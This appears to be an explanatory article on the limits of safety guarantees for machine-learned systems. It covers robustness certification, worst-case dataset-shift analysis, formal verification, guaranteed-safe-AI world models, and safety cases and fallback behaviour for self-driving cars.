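Here ε describes how closely the training data determine the rule, δ allows for an unlucky sample, and Θ measures how much small disagreements between rules in development can grow in use. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner is guaranteed to certify at least 93 percent of inputs if Θ is 2, but only 45 percent if Θ is 50. Balcan and colleagues show that Θ is small for some simple rules, such as straight-line boundaries between smoothly distributed classes. How to run their algorithm efficiently on neural networks remains an open question.

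An easier substitute is to score individual predictions. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, measure how much a classifier's learned probabilities would have to change before its prediction changed. In their experiments, mainly on a simple classifier called naive Bayes, this score still worked well with small training sets and with data that differed from the training data, while the usual measures of uncertainty got worse. A high score makes a prediction more trustworthy but does not prove it correct.

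### The worst case over a stated set of shifts

Developers who know what is likely to change can calculate how much worse a model could perform as a result. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) describes a method for doing this without new data. The user specifies which variables may change, which must keep the same distribution, and a proportion of cases, such as 40 percent. The method then searches the test data for the 40 percent of cases on which the model performs worst, subject to those conditions.

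The method was tested on a sepsis model, using data from 10,000 held-out emergency patients at one hospital, where doctors ordered a certain laboratory test for 11 percent of patients. It calculated how low the model's accuracy could fall if the pattern of test orders changed but the patients' ages, sexes and rates of sepsis stayed the same. At a second hospital in the same network, with similar patients, doctors ordered the test for 23 percent. The model's accuracy there was roughly equal to the worst case calculated for that ordering rate. The analysis also suggested that the model would do badly in hospitals that test nearly everyone instead of selecting patients who seem ill.

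The average error is guaranteed not to exceed the calculated worst case, apart from sampling error, if the real shift belongs to the stated set. Unusually, part of this assumption can be checked in advance, because a hospital considering buying the model can look up how often its own doctors order the test. It is harder to establish that nothing else differs, and the confirmation comes from only one pair of related hospitals.

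The method can make kinds of patient already in the data more common, but it can't add new ones. Selecting 40 percent of the data can raise the frequency of a given kind of patient by a factor of 2.5 at most. Subbaswamy and colleagues say that nobody can assess a model for intensive care using only data from an emergency department, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department.

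### Formal verification

Formal verification is the usual source of worst-case guarantees, such as a proof that very small changes to a photograph don't change its label.

A tiny network is enough to show the method and why it becomes expensive. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

Suppose a network computes 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that the output is always positive. Each of the two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), can reach 1, so subtracting both maximums gives a quick lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove it. But if the engineer treats positive and negative x separately, one of the units is always 0, and the output is at least 0.5 in both cases. This proof needs only two cases, but a network with 30 units that might each be on or off can require up to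 2³⁰, which is more than a billion.

Verification tools use better bounds to avoid most of these cases, but the computation required can still grow exponentially. The National Academies based their assessment of the state of the art on a 2023 competition in which teams tried to verify networks for image datasets such as CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Even fairly small networks for these datasets were hard to verify. Their images are 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels, while a car's camera may record several million pixels. The National Academies describe verification as "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models and consider it infeasible to get meaningful safety guarantees for large language models by scaling up existing methods.

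Another obstacle, besides size, is that proving the label stays the same doesn't show that the label is right. Balcan and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives every image the same label passes this test perfectly. A new photograph of the road also almost never lies within a tiny distance of one that someone has already labelled.

Engineers would rather prove that the detector responds to every image that contains a pedestrian. To do so, they would need an exact definition of that set of images, and a definition that settled every case would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector. If they used a second network as the definition, they would only prove that the two networks agree. Changes in the weather are also hard to define, since no simple formula for altering pixels turns a dry street into a wet one. Some researchers train a generative model to produce such changes and verify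 the detector against them, but the proof then covers only the rain that the model generates, which may differ from real rain.

Verification works much better when the inputs have a physical meaning. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 units and only five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Engineers can use these inputs to specify what the network should do when a slow aircraft is far away. The proofs assume that the sensors report the right distance.

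### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to extend such proofs from a network's outputs to their effects in the world. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

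For a robot arm in a factory, the world model might contain the layout of the cell, the arm's top speed and its braking time. The specification might be that the arm never moves while someone is within its reach. If people in the model can enter only through the gate, and opening the gate stops the arm before anyone can reach it, the verifier can prove that the arm meets the specification whatever its learned controller does. If a real worker climbs over the fence, the arm may still hurt them even though the proof is correct, because the model doesn't include that way of entering.

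Critics therefore object that the world model needs validating too, and that this is the original problem again. Under the proposal, experts should be able to read the world model and compare it with data, which would make it easier to check than a neural network. Where experts don't know something, the model can include a range of possibilities, and the proof has to hold for all of them. While the system is running, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe mode if the two differ.

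Stating the assumptions behind a guarantee is a real improvement on an unexamined test score. A safety engineer can read "people enter only through the gate", check whether it is true, and raise the fence if people can climb over it, but can't check and correct millions of parameters in the same way. The approach seems promising for a factory cell or a chemical plant, where people already know most of what matters.

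The answer is less convincing in an open environment. A world model that allowed for everything that might happen on a street would include a child running out from behind any parked car, and a taxi proven safe under that model would have to drive very slowly. If the engineers narrow what the model allows for to keep the taxi useful, they are again assuming that they have left out nothing important. The monitor detects only disagreements with the model that show up in its measurements, possibly after the damage is done. The safe mode also has to be safe in the situation where it is used, and stopping at a dark junction was not.

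### Engineering without a guarantee

Makers of safety-critical systems have always had to release products they couldn't prove safe. They justify this mainly with a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim about safety. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, is built around safety cases. Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers derive requirements for each learned component from the hazards of the whole system. The engineers then show that the component meets those requirements, subject to stated assumptions about the operational domain.

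The most useful part of a safety case for a learned system is probably its list of assumptions. If one assumption is that rain never exceeds a certain intensity, operators know what to measure and when the argument no longer applies. Hodge and colleagues want the system to keep checking during operation that its requirements are met and to log every violation, because a violation can invalidate the safety case.

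A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe after thirty years of successful flying. A safety case is supposed to prevent people from treating past performance as a guarantee.

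Fallback behaviour limits the harm when an assumption fails. The National Academies describe a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. It should slow down and move closer, which may let the camera recognise the object, and at night it can turn up its headlights. If the object is new and looks able to move, the car should leave it a very large margin. Slowing from 100 to 50 kilometres an hour doubles the time before the car reaches the object, from 3.6 to 7.2 seconds, and cuts the braking distance to about a quarter. The car has to detect the object to respond this way, but it doesn't have to identify it.

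Over time, engineers can retrain the system on the novelties it encounters, as the National Academies recommend for open worlds. An update then reaches every car, whereas human drivers mostly have to learn from their own mistakes.

The best evidence that this kind of engineering works is indirect. Waymo has a low rate of injury crashes, but its service combines geofences, remote helpers, recalls and frequent software updates. The crash figures can't show how much each contributes, or whether another company with a similar safety case would do as well. Individual repairs have had mixed results, as with the closed freeway lanes.

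Retraining also takes time. Suppose a new kind of cargo scooter goes on sale and a fleet of robotaxis encounters 20 of them a day. If engineers notice the problem after three days and need another 60 days to collect images, retrain the detector and test it, the cars will have encountered about 1,260 scooters before the update arrives. If they mishandle one in a hundred, that is about a dozen mistakes. Collecting examples of rarer things takes much longer. A fleet that drives four million miles a week encounters something that occurs once every 50 million miles about four times a year, so collecting 300 examples would take about 72 years unless engineers staged or simulated most of them.

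Engineers can't retrain a detector on something novel before a car first encounters it, because anything they collect in advance is no longer novel. The first car to encounter something new has to rely on its existing detector, drive at a cautious speed and leave plenty of room.
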